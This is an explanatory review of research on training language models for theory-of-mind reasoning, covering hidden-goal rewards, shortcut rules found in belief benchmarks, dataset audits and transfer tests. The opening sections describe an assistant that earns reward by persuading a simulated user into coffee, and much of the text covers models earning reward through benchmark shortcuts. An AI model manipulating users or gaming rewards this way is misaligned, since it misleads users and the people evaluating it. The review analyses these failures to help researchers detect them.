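Laidlaw and colleagues propose describing the task to a simulated user and a judge, but hiding it from the assistant. The judge, another language model, decides at the end whether the assistant achieved what the user wanted. An assistant that only convinces the user that all is well still gets a low score. For programming, the hidden task could be a set of tests that the finished code must pass, including some that the user never sees. In the example with the visitors, this reward would give 0.8 to the assistant that infers wishes and 0.4 to the one that talks everyone into coffee.

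Suh and colleagues used a reward of this kind to train one assistant with a fine-tuned user and another with a role-playing user. In both cases, the judges saw a summary of the user's goal, but the assistant never did. People preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user, so hiding the goal from the assistant does not make up for an unrealistic partner. The study measured preferences and the quality of replies, so it does not show whether the design reduced manipulation.

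Judging the assistant by the user's original wish also has a drawback. If a visitor wants tea and the assistant says the tea is stale, the visitor may sensibly switch to coffee, and a judge who knows only the original wish would mark that as a failure. A designer could let the simulated user change its mind when it learns something true and relevant, but would then have to specify which reasons should persuade a person.

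Other recent designs have the simulated user produce the reward. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), the simulator generates a hidden state with each message that includes a rating of the assistant. A 1.5-billion-parameter assistant trained on these ratings satisfied more items on a checklist for good replies than one trained with an external judge, and training took less computation. But a user whom the assistant has talked into coffee would report being satisfied, so the assistant could earn this reward with the strategy in the table.

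*Mind2Dialogue* (2026) does not reward user satisfaction. One assistant sees the simulated user's beliefs, goals and circumstances and uses them to write replies. A second model learns to reproduce those replies from the conversation alone. Training doesn't reward this second model for how the user feels later, so it has no incentive to change the user's mind. But it may learn to guess at things the conversation doesn't reveal. If the first assistant reassures a user because it has been told the user is anxious, and the messages give no hint of anxiety, the second can reproduce that reply only by assuming that users who write such messages are usually anxious.

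## How models earn the reward without tracking anyone's mind

Some of the failures described so far, such as the catch-all goal that would explain any action, came from the reward itself. A model can also learn the wrong skill when the reward works as intended. If a simple pattern in the training stories predicts the stored answer, a model can earn full marks by following it, without working out what anyone saw.

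Zhong and colleagues suspected this after seeing that the models trained by Lu and colleagues did better on fourth-order questions than on easier ones. A model they trained themselves on Hi-ToM showed the same pattern, scoring over 95% on third- and fourth-order questions but 89.5% on first- and second-order ones. More deeply nested beliefs should be harder to track, so they read through the stories and found a rule that gives the stored answer without working through the nested beliefs.

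### The rule in Hi-ToM

The rule uses only the first person named in the question. It answers with the object's location when that person left the room, whatever happened afterwards. Zhong and colleagues report that it gets 95% of Hi-ToM right overall and 99% of the third- and fourth-order questions.

The marble story shows when a model can earn the reward without tracking anyone's mind. Sally and Anne are in the kitchen, and the marble is in the basket. Sally leaves. Anne moves the marble to the box, then leaves too.

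| Story | Question | Answer from the rule | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | Where does Sally think Anne thinks the marble is? | Basket | Basket |
| Sally secretly watches the move through the keyhole | Where does Sally think Anne thinks the marble is? | Basket | Box |
| As above | Where does Anne think Sally thinks the marble is? | Box | Basket |

In the first row, Sally has learned nothing since she left, so she assumes that Anne still thinks the marble is in the basket. The rule fails in the keyhole case because Sally learns something after leaving. Hi-ToM has no secret witnesses, so a model trained on it never loses points for ignoring them.

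In the third row, the rule fails even without a keyhole, because the marble moves after Sally leaves but before Anne does. This should happen often in Hi-ToM, since He and colleagues write that they choose the people in each question at random. The outermost of the four people in a fourth-order question would then be the first of them to leave only a quarter of the time, which makes the reported 99% hard to explain. Perhaps the questions are less random than the paper suggests, or the program that Zhong and colleagues tested does more than they describe in their one sentence about it.

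He and colleagues tried to prevent shortcuts by adding deceptive conversations, so that the answer would not simply be the object's first or last location, and irrelevant sentences such as "Jack likes the red_container". They also checked that correct answers were spread through the stories, with between 18.8% and 28.7% in each quarter. These measures work against a model that always picks the last container, but they do much less against a rule based on when people leave.

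### Rules in the other three datasets

Zhong and colleagues found simpler rules in ExploreToM, ToMi and FANToM:

| Dataset | Rule | Accuracy where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| ExploreToM | If the question asks "In which room", name the only room in the story, or the most prominent one | 98% |
| ExploreToM | If it asks about a container, name the last one mentioned | 72% |
| ToMi | If it contains "really" or "now", name the last container | 100% |
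| ToMi | If it refers to the beginning, name the first container | 98% |
| FANToM | If it asks whether someone knows a fact, say yes if their name appears in the short version of the conversation | 85% |
| FANToM | If there are two options and one contains "does not provide", choose the other | 100% |

The room rule covers 58% of the questions in ExploreToM and gets 98% of those right. The container rule covers the other 42% and gets 72% right, so together the two rules answer about 87% of all the questions correctly. Adding a rule that names the first container when a question asks about the beginning raises this to 91%.

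The ToMi rules are the least troubling. A question about where the apple really is doesn't test beliefs, and naming the last container is a sensible way to answer it. Zhong and colleagues report that the two rules reach 75% on ToMi overall, presumably including guesses on the belief questions. A model could therefore earn most of the reward without learning anything about beliefs, but a designer can fix much of this problem by removing the factual questions or scoring them separately.

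The FANToM rules work because of an accident of wording. The phrase "does not provide" appears only in wrong options, so a model can reject any option that contains it without reading the conversation. In ExploreToM, the problem is the plots. If a story has only one room, everybody in it agrees on which room the apple is in, so asking which room Anne thinks it is in has the same answer as asking which room it is in.

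### How training finds a rule

Suppose a model at first tracks beliefs in half of its attempts at ExploreToM and uses the two rules in the other half. It makes mistakes when tracking beliefs, so those attempts are right 60% of the time, while the rules are right 87% of the time. A correct answer earns the same reward either way, so the attempts that use the rules earn more on average, and GRPO makes them more common.

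Once the model uses the rules every time, it has little chance to recover, because all eight of its attempts at a question give the same answer. On the 13% of questions where the rules fail, all eight are wrong, so training has no correct attempt to reinforce.

Models have some habits of this kind before this training begins. When He and colleagues tested GPT-4 in 2023, 72.4% of its second-order answers matched its first-order answers, although the correct answers matched in only 30.9% of cases. Training on Hi-ToM would penalize that habit, but it would reward any habit that happened to fit the answer key.

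*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) studies the effect in a controlled experiment outside theory of mind. The researchers took 500 factual questions, which usually call for a web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which usually call for a Python program. They inserted an irrelevant cue into every question of one kind and trained an agent to choose between the tools. With these 1,000 examples, agents reliably learned shortcuts based on the cue. Because the cue was the only thing the researchers changed, they could be confident that it caused the change in behaviour. Researchers could run a similar experiment with belief stories by planting a known shortcut in a clean dataset and measuring how soon a model starts to use it.

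### Checking a dataset before training

Zhong and colleagues turned their discovery into an audit that a designer can run before training:

1. Take a small sample of questions with their stories and answers, spread evenly over the types of question, the orders and the correct answers.
2. Give the sample to a language model and ask it to propose shortcuts, such as "name the last container".
3. Write each proposal as a short program that involves no learning.
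4. Run the program on different questions from the same dataset.
5. Flag the dataset if the program's accuracy is at least 20 percentage points above the baseline and a statistical test makes chance an unlikely explanation (p < 0.05). The baseline is the accuracy of random guessing or of always giving the commonest answer, whichever is higher.
6. Repeat the procedure three times, since the language model may overlook a shortcut the first time.

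A separate check looks for clues in the wording, such as the length of an option or the number of words it shares with the story. It uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a feature Z and the correctness of an option Y, the score is

$$S(Z) = \frac{H(Y) - H(Y \mid Z)}{H(Y)}$$

H(Y) is the uncertainty about whether an option is correct before the feature is known, and H(Y | Z) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. A score of 0 means the feature doesn't help predict the answer, and 1 means it fully determines the answer. Zhong and colleagues average the scores of all the features and flag the dataset if the average is 0.15 or more.

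Suppose each question has four options and the longest one is correct half the time. The feature "is the longest option" then scores only 0.09, well below the threshold. But a program that always picks the longest option gets 50% right, 25 points above the baseline, so the first check would flag the dataset if the language model proposed that program.

Zhong and colleagues ran the audit on all eight datasets described earlier. Hi-ToM, ExploreToM, ToMi and FANToM failed, and OpenToM, ToMATO, MMToM-QA and MuMA-ToM passed.

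### What the audit can miss

A pass means that this procedure found no strong shortcut, and Zhong and colleagues accept that some may remain undiscovered. They estimate that language models find about 80% of simple shortcuts. The procedure tests only the rules that are proposed, and a rule that takes two pages to describe is unlikely to be proposed, although a neural network could still learn it.

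The thresholds also let through shortcuts that a model could exploit. On questions with two equally common answers, a rule that is right 69% of the time passes. Weak rules that pass individually can also raise a model's score further when combined. Suppose four rules each give the right answer on a different tenth of a dataset of such questions and are no better than guessing elsewhere. Each alone scores 55% and passes easily, but a model that learned all four would score 70%.

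Averaging hides strong clues in the wording. A feature that gives away every answer scores 1, but if the audit averages it with nine features that score 0, the result is 0.1 and the dataset passes. Flagging a dataset on its highest-scoring feature would avoid this. Zhong and colleagues also name only textual features, so the audit could miss a clue in the videos of MMToM-QA or MuMA-ToM, such as a camera that lingers on the object a person wants.

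All four datasets that passed include questions about goals, intentions or attitudes, while the other four mostly contain questions about who thinks or knows what. Zhong and colleagues conclude that questions answerable by tracking alone are especially prone to shortcuts. This makes sense, because a script that tracks locations produces regular answers that another short script can often reproduce. But the audit may also be worse at finding shortcuts in questions that require more than tracking. The rule "name the last container" takes one line of code, whereas a cliché about how people feel when someone moves their belongings is hard to program, even if a language model could exploit it.

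### Training on a dataset with shortcuts

Zhong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on ExploreToM, then tested them on Hi-ToM. They used supervised fine-tuning, reward training with written reasoning, and reward training in which the model answers directly.

| Training | 3B: ExploreToM | 3B: Hi-ToM | 7B: ExploreToM | 7B: Hi-ToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5% | 38.5% | 62.0% | 43.6% |
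| Fine-tuning | 96.4% | 32.5% | 95.8% | 34.2% |
| Reward, with reasoning | 93.2% | 31.3% | 94.3% | 35.3% |
| Reward, direct answer | 95.8% | 32.0% | 96.1% | 34.0% |

All three methods raised accuracy on ExploreToM above 93% and lowered it on Hi-ToM, so the choice between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can't have caused this pattern.

The ExploreToM scores would also mislead a developer about how to train a model. For the 7B model, direct answers scored highest and written reasoning lowest, the reverse of the order on the datasets that passed the audit. The gap is only 1.8 points, but even a tie would suggest that reasoning wastes computation. The larger model had almost no advantage, and after fine-tuning it scored slightly below the smaller one. Zhong and colleagues suggest that learning a few simple rules takes so little capacity that the extra parameters don't help.

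The known rules do not account for everything the models learned. Together, the three ExploreToM rules answer 91% of questions correctly. If the test has the same mix of questions, a model that scores 94.3% must be right on more than a third of the questions where those rules fail. It may have found other shortcuts, or it may track mental states to some extent.

Hi-ToM is also an imperfect test of what the models lost, because it has its own shortcut. A model that has learned to name the last container will do badly on stories in which people leave before the object's final move. The drop of 6 to 10 points is what one would expect if the models applied the ExploreToM rules to stories where those rules give wrong answers. It does not show that the models became worse at inferring beliefs.

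An earlier experiment had the opposite result. In 2024, Sclar and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 79,700 of their ExploreToM questions, and its accuracy rose from 30% to 59% on Hi-ToM and from 68% to 95% on ToMi. Shared shortcuts could explain part of the ToMi gain, because naming the first or last container often gives the right answer on both ExploreToM and ToMi, but they explain the Hi-ToM gain less easily. Sclar and colleagues also used a different model from Zhong and colleagues, and a training set that mixed bare plots with full stories. Either difference could matter. But when Sarangi and Salam trained a 7B model on 900 ExploreToM questions, they also saw a fall, from 44.4% to 37.1% on Hi-ToM. The damage that Zhong and colleagues found may therefore depend on how a developer selects and uses the data, as well as on the dataset itself.

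### Warning signs in a training run

The clearest sign of a shortcut is a model that does better as the questions get harder. Sarangi and Salam trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B on different orders of Hi-ToM, with 900 questions each time, and tested every copy on all four orders:

| Orders in training | First order | Second order | Third order | Fourth order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8% | 48.3% | 29.2% | 34.2% |
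| First | 75.0% | 56.7% | 38.3% | 27.5% |
| Second | 41.7% | 67.5% | 76.7% | 70.8% |
| Fourth | 35.0% | 52.5% | 73.3% | 85.8% |
| First to third | 73.3% | 77.5% | 86.7% | 94.2% |
| All four | 63.3% | 71.7% | 85.8% | 94.2% |

The untrained model did worse on higher-order questions, as people do. The model trained on the first three orders did better with each successive order, and best on the fourth, which it had never seen. Adding fourth-order questions to its training did not raise that score. Sarangi and Salam conclude that the trained model had exploited patterns in the templates that become more useful at higher orders.

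In the model trained only on fourth-order questions, first-order accuracy fell from 65.8% to 35.0%, which is a hint about the pattern. The rule that Zhong and colleagues describe would not cause this drop, because a first-order question asks only what one named person thinks, and the place where she last saw the object is usually the correct answer.

An even cruder rule would fit better, in which the model ignores the names and answers with the object's location at the time the first person left the room. If nobody talks afterwards, a chain of beliefs stops changing as soon as anyone in it leaves, because that person sees no later moves and the others know it. The rule is therefore right whenever the first person to leave is named in the question. A fourth-order question names four of the five people, so this happens 80% of the time. For third-, second- and first-order questions, it happens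 60%, 40% and 20% of the time. Actual scores would be somewhat higher, because the object sometimes stays where it is, and then the rule is right whoever is named.

The model's scores were 85.8%, 73.3%, 52.5% and 35.0%. The match is close, but many Hi-ToM stories include conversations that complicate the calculation, and Sarangi and Salam do not report testing this rule. The rule does explain how a model can score higher on questions that should be harder, because the more people a question names, the more likely the first person to leave is among them.

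Another sign is that accuracy keeps rising on the training datasets but stays flat on others, as Sarangi and Salam found when they followed their models over ten passes through the training data. In the 2026 version of the paper, they add that the gains they did see on outside datasets came at unpredictable points in the run and did not extend to other outside datasets. A developer who tests every saved version of a model on one outside dataset and keeps the best could easily mistake such a gain for progress.

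Reasoning that shrinks or stops making sense is a weaker sign, since a model may also write less when a task is easy for it. Ratings by other language models can help, but only if the developer looks at each quality separately. In the ExploreToM experiment, the rating for logical consistency fell from 4.5 to 1.0 out of 10, but the average of the three ratings rose from 5.2 to 6.3 because those for faithfulness and efficiency went up.

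If the audit has found a rule, a developer can test whether a model relies on it by dividing the test questions into those where the rule gives the right answer and those where it doesn't. A model that relies on the rule will do well on the first group and fail most of the second, while one that tracks beliefs should do about equally well on both, provided they are equally difficult.

### Repairing the training data

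Balancing the labels is the easiest fix. It stops a model from earning reward by always saying "no", but not from using a shortcut that depends on the story. In FANToM, a model could still answer "yes" whenever a person's name appears in the conversation, even if half of the correct answers were "yes".

Adding factual questions is meant to stop a model from always naming a place where the object isn't. But words such as "really" distinguish factual questions from belief questions, so a model can learn a separate rule for each. True-belief questions are harder to answer this way because they are worded the same as false-belief questions. The answer to "Where will Sally look?" depends on whether she left before the move or stayed to watch, so the model has to use the story. The Hi-ToM rule still gives the correct answer, though. If Sally watches Anne move the marble to the box and then leaves,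 the marble was in the box when she left, so the rule gives "box".

Sarangi and Salam included factual and true-belief questions in their training data, and they chose their ExploreToM questions so that 70% required theory of mind. Training still reversed the usual order of difficulty. Even a model trained on Hi-ToM, FANToM and ExploreToM together scored 70.8% on first-order questions and 90.8% on fourth-order ones. They report no comparison with data that lacked these measures, so the measures may have reduced the reversal somewhat, but they did not prevent it.

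Sclar and colleagues, who tried to generate better stories from the start, call a question interesting if its answer depends on which character it asks about. In stories generated at random from the actions available in ToMi, 91% to 95% of the questions were not interesting, and at least 78% of the stories had no interesting question. A model could therefore earn most of the reward on random stories by assuming that every character knows everything. The researchers varied the share of training stories with at least one interesting question from 0% to 100% and found that a high share was crucial for accuracy on ToMi.

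They also searched for stories that language models get wrong. They built each plot three actions at a time, tested a model with questions about each unfinished plot, and gave priority to the plots on which the model did worst. GPT-4o scored as low as 9% on one set of the resulting stories. However, a plot that is hard for GPT-4o may still have only one room, and the rules that Zhong and colleagues later found could still answer most of the questions.

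Making the stories more natural can make their labels less reliable. A human checker agreed with 99% of 100 labels for the bare plots, but with only 89% after a language model rewrote the plots as ordinary prose. The rewriting sometimes made a story ambiguous while the stored answer stayed the same. Training on such a story can penalize a model for reading it correctly.

Hou, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *ToM-Synth* against training on tests at all, because models then overfit to them. They propose a separate training set built from 6,912 structured social units. This keeps the tests out of training, but a program that assembles stories from standard parts can introduce its own regularities, so such a set needs an audit too.

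A designer could also combine the search with the audit by looking for stories in which the known rules fail, such as the one with the keyhole. The designer should mix these with stories in which the rules work, so that each rule is right about as often as a guess. If the marble can only be in the basket or the box and a rule is always wrong, a model can earn full marks by applying the rule and giving the other answer.

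## Testing whether the skill carries over to new cases

A model trained on data without known shortcuts may still learn only how one group of stories works. Researchers therefore test for transfer, which is success on cases that differ from the training data in story, format, depth or setting.

A trained model's score on new cases means little without the untrained model's score on the same cases. The untrained model should also be allowed to reason before it answers. Otherwise, the trained model may score higher only because it writes out its reasoning.

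The table lists six kinds of transfer test, roughly from easiest to hardest, for a model that has learned to answer "Where does Sally think the marble is?"

| What changes | Example of a test |
|---|---|
| Depth of nesting | "Where does Anne think Sally thinks the marble is?" |
| Setting | A nurse leaves the ward, and a colleague moves her thermometer from a drawer to a tray |
| Answer format | "List everyone who knows where the marble is" |
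| Dataset | A conversation between two friends, with questions about what each of them wants |
| One decisive detail | Sally stays and watches the move, so the answer changes from "basket" to "box" |
| Response | Sally comes back for her marble, and the model has to help her find it |

### Deeper nesting

Zhong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on only the first-order questions in OpenToM or ToMATO, then tested it on second-order ones. They compared reward training, in which the model reasons before answering, with supervised fine-tuning on the stored answers.

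| Training | OpenToM: first order (seen) | OpenToM: second order (new) | ToMATO: first order (seen) | ToMATO: second order (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.67% | 45.67% | 72.96% | 62.22% |
| Fine-tuning | 93.00% | 65.33% | 88.08% | 81.74% |
| Reward, with reasoning | 95.00% | 74.33% | 89.32% | 84.78% |

Both methods raised accuracy on questions deeper than any in the training data, and reward training raised it more. Training on the deeper questions still helped considerably. A model trained with rewards on both first-order and second-order OpenToM questions scored 87.67% on the second-order questions, 13 points higher than one trained with rewards on first-order questions alone.

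On ToMATO, most of reward training's advantage came from questions about what one character thinks another knows, where it scored 87.79% against 76.53% for fine-tuning. The two methods tied on questions about what one character thinks another wants (85.66%) or feels (82.61%). These results therefore show no sign that reward training transfers better than fine-tuning to questions about what somebody wants.

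Models can also answer some second-order questions correctly without second-order reasoning. In one OpenToM story, James throws a plum from the cupboard into the bin while Lorenzo watches. The question is whether, from Lorenzo's perspective, James thinks the plum is still in its initial location, and the answer is no. A model that considers only what James thinks, or only where the plum is, also answers no. If Lorenzo had left before James moved the plum, the right answer would be yes, and both simpler methods would fail. A stricter test would report accuracy separately for the questions where ignoring one of the people changes the answer.

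The gains on unseen fourth-order questions in Hi-ToM are much larger but are weaker evidence, because a model can answer almost all of those questions with a shortcut.

### New settings

To test the models in new settings, Zhong and colleagues had GPT-5 move OpenToM's household stories to a hospital, a museum and an airport or aircraft cabin without changing the logic of who saw and wanted what. The reward-trained model's accuracy fell only slightly, from 89.14% to an average of 88.22%. The fine-tuned model's fell from 83.14% to 75.99%. The untrained model scored about 46% on both versions, so there was no sign that the new stories were harder.

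They also used versions of MMToM-QA set in places such as outer space and a medieval castle. The reward-trained model dropped from 83.30% in the familiar apartment to 80.86% in five new settings, and the fine-tuned model from 74.30% to 66.99%. (The paper prints 68.99% for the last figure, but the five scores it lists average 66.99%.)

These results show that the reward-trained model's skill does not depend on kitchens and cupboards. But the new versions keep the structure of the old stories, so a rule based on that structure would transfer equally well. In real life, a change of setting can change what an action reveals, as when someone opens a fridge in a hospital instead of at home. The new versions can't test whether a model notices this, because they preserve every answer.

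### A different answer format

Sarangi and Salam tested whether a model could use the same knowledge in a different kind of answer. They took the version of Qwen2.5-7B that had scored 91.5% on FANToM's yes/no questions and asked it to list the people who knew a given fact or could answer a given question.

The trained model scored 40.9% on these lists, while the untrained model scored 43.0% when prompted to reason step by step. Training raised accuracy from 38.0% to 43.4% on lists of who had access to a fact, but lowered it from 48.0% to 38.3% on lists of who could answer a question.

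A complete list is harder to get right than a single yes or no. If a model judges each of four people in a conversation correctly 91.5% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will get all four right in about 70% of cases. So a fall from 91.5% to 70% would be compatible with full transfer. A fall to 40.9%, slightly below the untrained model's score, suggests that very little of what the model learned was how to track who had heard what.

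Changing a test's format can also raise a model's score. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* reports that DeepSeek-R1 and the reasoning version of Qwen3-8B did much better on Hi-ToM when the researchers removed the answer options. It is therefore risky to judge a model's grasp of other minds from a single format.

### New datasets

Sarangi and Salam trained seven models from Qwen2.5-7B, using Hi-ToM, FANToM and ExploreToM alone and in every combination. They tested the models mainly on OpenToM, which was not used to train any of them.

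| Training data | OpenToM | FANToM lists |
|---|---|---|
| None, told to reason step by step | 59.2% | 43.0% |
| Hi-ToM | 59.9% | 45.8% |
| FANToM | 59.9% | 40.9% |
| ExploreToM | 60.0% | 43.2% |
| Hi-ToM and FANToM | 61.8% | 44.0% |
| Hi-ToM and ExploreToM | 61.2% | 45.9% |
| FANToM and ExploreToM | 56.9% | 43.6% |
| All three | 59.4% | 41.8% |

The OpenToM test had about 600 questions, so each score has a standard error of about two points. Even the best result, a gain of 2.6 points, could be due to chance. The model trained on all three datasets did no better than those trained on one, so variety in the training data did not help.

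The measured improvement depends on the choice of baseline. The untrained model scored only 55.3% without the instruction to reason step by step, and all seven models seem to have improved on that score, the best by 6.5 points.

All seven trained models did better than the untrained one on questions about how full a container is, but worse on questions about how accessible an object is. This pattern is small and doesn't show up in the averages. To answer the accessibility questions, a model has to know, for example, that people don't rummage in each other's bags, and nothing in the three training sets rewards it for using such knowledge.

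The title of Sarangi and Salam's 2025 paper states that small models do not learn a generalizable theory of mind. The title of the 2026 version asks whether they can learn a robust one, and a new subtitle limits the investigation to the false-belief task. In the new abstract, they also drop the claim that long training leads models to "hack" patterns in the data, with no change or a decline in performance elsewhere. They now acknowledge some erratic gains on outside datasets. Their answer is still no, but more cautious, calling the learned behaviour "likely" a form of narrow overfitting.

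A study of first-person video by Hou and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Ordinary reward training raised accuracy by 28 points on familiar kinds of question, but their results imply that on the 120 questions from another dataset, the number of correct answers rose only from 62 to 63.

Zhong and colleagues obtained better results with a model trained on OpenToM, which had passed their audit for shortcuts:

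| Training on OpenToM | ToMATO | ExploreToM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 62.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 56.8% | 63.5% |
| Reward, with reasoning | 70.4% | 71.0% |

The larger gain, from 62% to 71% on ExploreToM, is less convincing. ExploreToM failed the same audit, and three simple rules answer 91% of its questions, so a model can improve on it without getting better at reasoning about beliefs. OpenToM and ExploreToM both contain stories about people moving objects, so the model may have become better at finding the last container mentioned.

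ToMATO is a better test because it passed the audit and the model had to apply what it learned from stories about objects to conversations about what people want and feel. The model gained 2.9 points on it, close to the best gain on OpenToM in the other study.

### Changing one detail

Researchers can also find out what a model relies on by changing a single detail so that the correct answer flips. Zhong and colleagues had GPT-5 find and change the words that decide the answer in stories from OpenToM and ToMATO, then check the result. For instance, changing "like" to "dislike" can turn a character's annoyance at losing something into relief.

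| Training | OpenToM: original | OpenToM: edited | Flip score | ToMATO: original | ToMATO: edited | Flip score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.00% | 46.00% | 0.00 | 69.00% | 68.00% | 0.54 |
| Fine-tuning | 83.14% | 66.00% | 0.59 | 87.92% | 73.80% | 0.70 |
| Reward, with reasoning | 89.14% | 81.24% | 0.79 | 90.00% | 85.33% | 0.84 |

The flip score takes the stories a model got right before the edit and estimates the share it also gets right afterwards. The accuracies before and after the edit set a minimum for this share, but they don't determine it on their own because they don't show whether the model's mistakes fall on the same stories.

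Take 100 pairs of stories from OpenToM. The reward-trained model gets about 11 of the originals and 19 of the edited versions wrong. Even if these mistakes all fall on different pairs, at most 30 pairs contain a mistake, and the model gets both versions right in the other 70. That is 70 of the 89 originals it answered correctly, or 79%. With exact figures, the calculation is

$$\frac{A_{\text{original}} + A_{\text{edited}} - 1}{A_{\text{original}}} = \frac{0.8914 + 0.8124 - 1}{0.8914} \approx 0.79$$

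For the fine-tuned model, the lower bound is (0.8314 + 0.6600 − 1) / 0.8314, or about 0.59. The untrained model's lower bound on OpenToM is 0 because its two accuracies add up to less than 1, so it might never have got both versions of a story right.

These shares are minimum values. The share is highest when a model's mistakes overlap as much as possible, in which case it equals the edited accuracy divided by the original accuracy. The true share therefore lies between 0.79 and 0.91 for the reward-trained model and between 0.59 and 0.79 for the fine-tuned one. Because these ranges meet only at about 0.79, the reward-trained model almost certainly adjusts to the edits more consistently. Counting the pairs would give the exact shares.

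Zhong and colleagues conclude that reward training leads the model to base its reasoning on what causes the answer. They found that most of its remaining mistakes came from edits that left the correct answer ambiguous, so the test may understate the model's consistency.

However, a model can pass this test with a crude rule. If it answers "negative" whenever a character likes something that another person takes away, and "positive" whenever the character dislikes it, the model will flip its answer correctly without considering whether the character saw anything. Passing the test shows that the model responds to the decisive word, unlike a rule such as "name the last container", but doesn't show how the model gets from that word to the answer.

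Edits that should not change the answer would reveal whether a model is using the crude rule. In the story of the rubber duck, Sam is unhappy because he loves the duck and watches Amy take it. A model that tracks whose wish matters would change its answer if the story said Sam disliked the duck, but not if it changed how Amy feels about ducks or added a third person who dislikes them.

### From answers to actions

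In all these tests the model answers questions, but an assistant also has to use what it has inferred. *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues, 2026) starts from earlier work by Yuling Gu and colleagues, which found that language models can correctly say what a character knows and still fail to predict what that character will do.

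In one example, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer's latte. While she is busy, a coworker replaces the oat milk with almond milk. A model may infer that Noor missed the swap and still predict that she will fetch more oat milk. Oh and colleagues therefore had models write an if-then rule before answering. In Noor's case, the rule could be that if she thinks the pitcher still holds oat milk, she will make the latte with it. The reward depended only on the final answer and the format, including whether the rule contained the word "if".

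Across four datasets and five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, reward training averaged 74.2% with rules and 67.0% with free reasoning. The improvement came mainly from questions about where people think things are. It averaged between 11 and 12 points on Hi-ToM and ToMi, but only about 4 points on BigToM, the dataset chosen to test the link between beliefs and actions. On BigToM, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 93.1% with rules and 92.8% with free reasoning, which had left little room for improvement.

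Some of the rules did carry over to another model. GPT-4o-mini was generally more accurate when the story included rules from the models with at least 3 billion parameters. Rules from the two smallest models lowered its accuracy, even though writing them had usually made those models more accurate. A small model may therefore learn to write a rule that leads it to the right answer but makes little sense to a reader.

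Asking a model to predict what Noor will do still only checks its reply against a stored answer. A helpful assistant would tell her about the almond milk before she serves it. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) found in *Can Large Language Models Adapt to Other Agents In-Context?* that models could play simple games badly even when told the other player's next move and the payoffs, so a model that predicts correctly may still fail to help. Zhong and colleagues list the lack of a test of whether the model helps as a limitation of their work, and Sarangi and Salam did not include one either.

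### Why the two studies disagree

Zhong and colleagues report robust generalization, while Sarangi and Salam report almost none, but their measurements conflict less than their conclusions. The table shows how many points reward training added on familiar and new kinds of question. The last column divides the gain on new kinds by the gain on familiar ones. This ratio is only a rough guide, because points are harder to gain on some datasets than on others.

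| Study | Trained on | Tested on | Gain on familiar questions | Gain on new questions | Share carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | OpenToM, household stories | OpenToM, new settings | 42.7 | 41.9 | 98% |
| Zhong and colleagues | OpenToM, first order | OpenToM, second order | 44.3 | 28.7 | 65% |
| Zhong and colleagues | OpenToM | ExploreToM | 42.7 | 9.0 | 21% |
| Zhong and colleagues | OpenToM | ToMATO | 42.7 | 2.9 | 7% |
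| Sarangi and Salam | Hi-ToM | OpenToM | 38.5 | 0.7 | 2% |
| Sarangi and Salam | FANToM, yes/no | FANToM, lists | 64.5 | −2.1 | −3% |

Most of the skill carried over to a new setting or one more level of nesting within the same dataset, but very little carried over to a different dataset, even in the study that reported more transfer. Zhong and colleagues describe their ToMATO baseline only as zero-shot. If that model answered without reasoning first, a prompt to reason might have produced part of the 2.9-point gain, as it did for the untrained model on OpenToM.

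Model size can't explain the remaining difference, because both groups used the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. Their results may not hold for much larger models, which might already have a more general skill that training could build on.

Zhong and colleagues favour the explanation that models learn shortcuts. All three of Sarangi and Salam's training sets failed the audit, and OpenToM passed it. A model that earns its reward by naming the only room in the story learns nothing it can use on another dataset. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has directly compared training on data that passes the audit with training on data that fails it. Zhong and colleagues trained one model on OpenToM and tested it on ToMATO and ExploreToM, and trained another on ExploreToM and tested it on Hi-ToM. Testing both models on ToMATO would show whether training on clean data transfers better.

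Overlap between datasets probably matters too. The model trained on OpenToM gained three times as much on ExploreToM, which also has stories about moved objects, as on the conversations in ToMATO. But overlap alone is not enough, since Hi-ToM and ExploreToM both share this kind of story with OpenToM, and training on them did not improve results on OpenToM.

The two groups also trained differently. Zhong and colleagues used about 2,800 questions from OpenToM and a learning rate 40 times that of Sarangi and Salam, who used 900 questions per dataset and made up to ten passes through them. Sarangi and Salam's models learned the training datasets very well, so too little training is unlikely to explain the lack of transfer. Training on too few different stories might be a better explanation.

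The separate claim that reward training transfers better than fine-tuning depends on the fine-tuning baseline. Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned their baseline models only on stored answers, and the models learned to reply without reasoning. That may be why fine-tuning on OpenToM cut accuracy on ToMATO by more than 10 points. A model fine-tuned on good reasoning traces might not lose its ability to reason on new datasets.

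Oh and colleagues also fine-tuned on answers alone, but used the same learning rate as for reward training. Average accuracy across their five models and four datasets was 66.7% for fine-tuning and 67.0% for reward training with free reasoning. Hi-ToM and ToMi, where shortcuts exist, make up half of that average. On OpenToM, reward training scored 3.4 points higher than fine-tuning at 7 billion parameters and half a point lower at 14 billion. These tests used new questions from familiar datasets, so they don't show which method transfers better. The results suggest that the 6-point lead Zhong and colleagues found on OpenToM depends partly on the training settings.

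### Training on mathematics and code

AI companies train reasoning models by reward, largely on mathematics and programming. This training might also build a general reasoning skill that helps a model keep track of what several people know. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* compares models with and without this kind of reasoning on three tests. The broadest, ToMBench, covers beliefs, desires, emotions and intentions.

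| Comparison | Hi-ToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 69.4% → 54.9% | 78.2% → 74.9% | 76.3% → 80.1% |
| GPT-4o → o3 | 60.7% → 74.7% | 82.2% → 81.7% | 79.7% → 81.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off → on | 55.8% → 48.1% | 70.5% → 64.8% | 67.4% → 72.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off → on | 58.6% → 68.0% | 73.2% → 71.4% | 75.4% → 77.5% |

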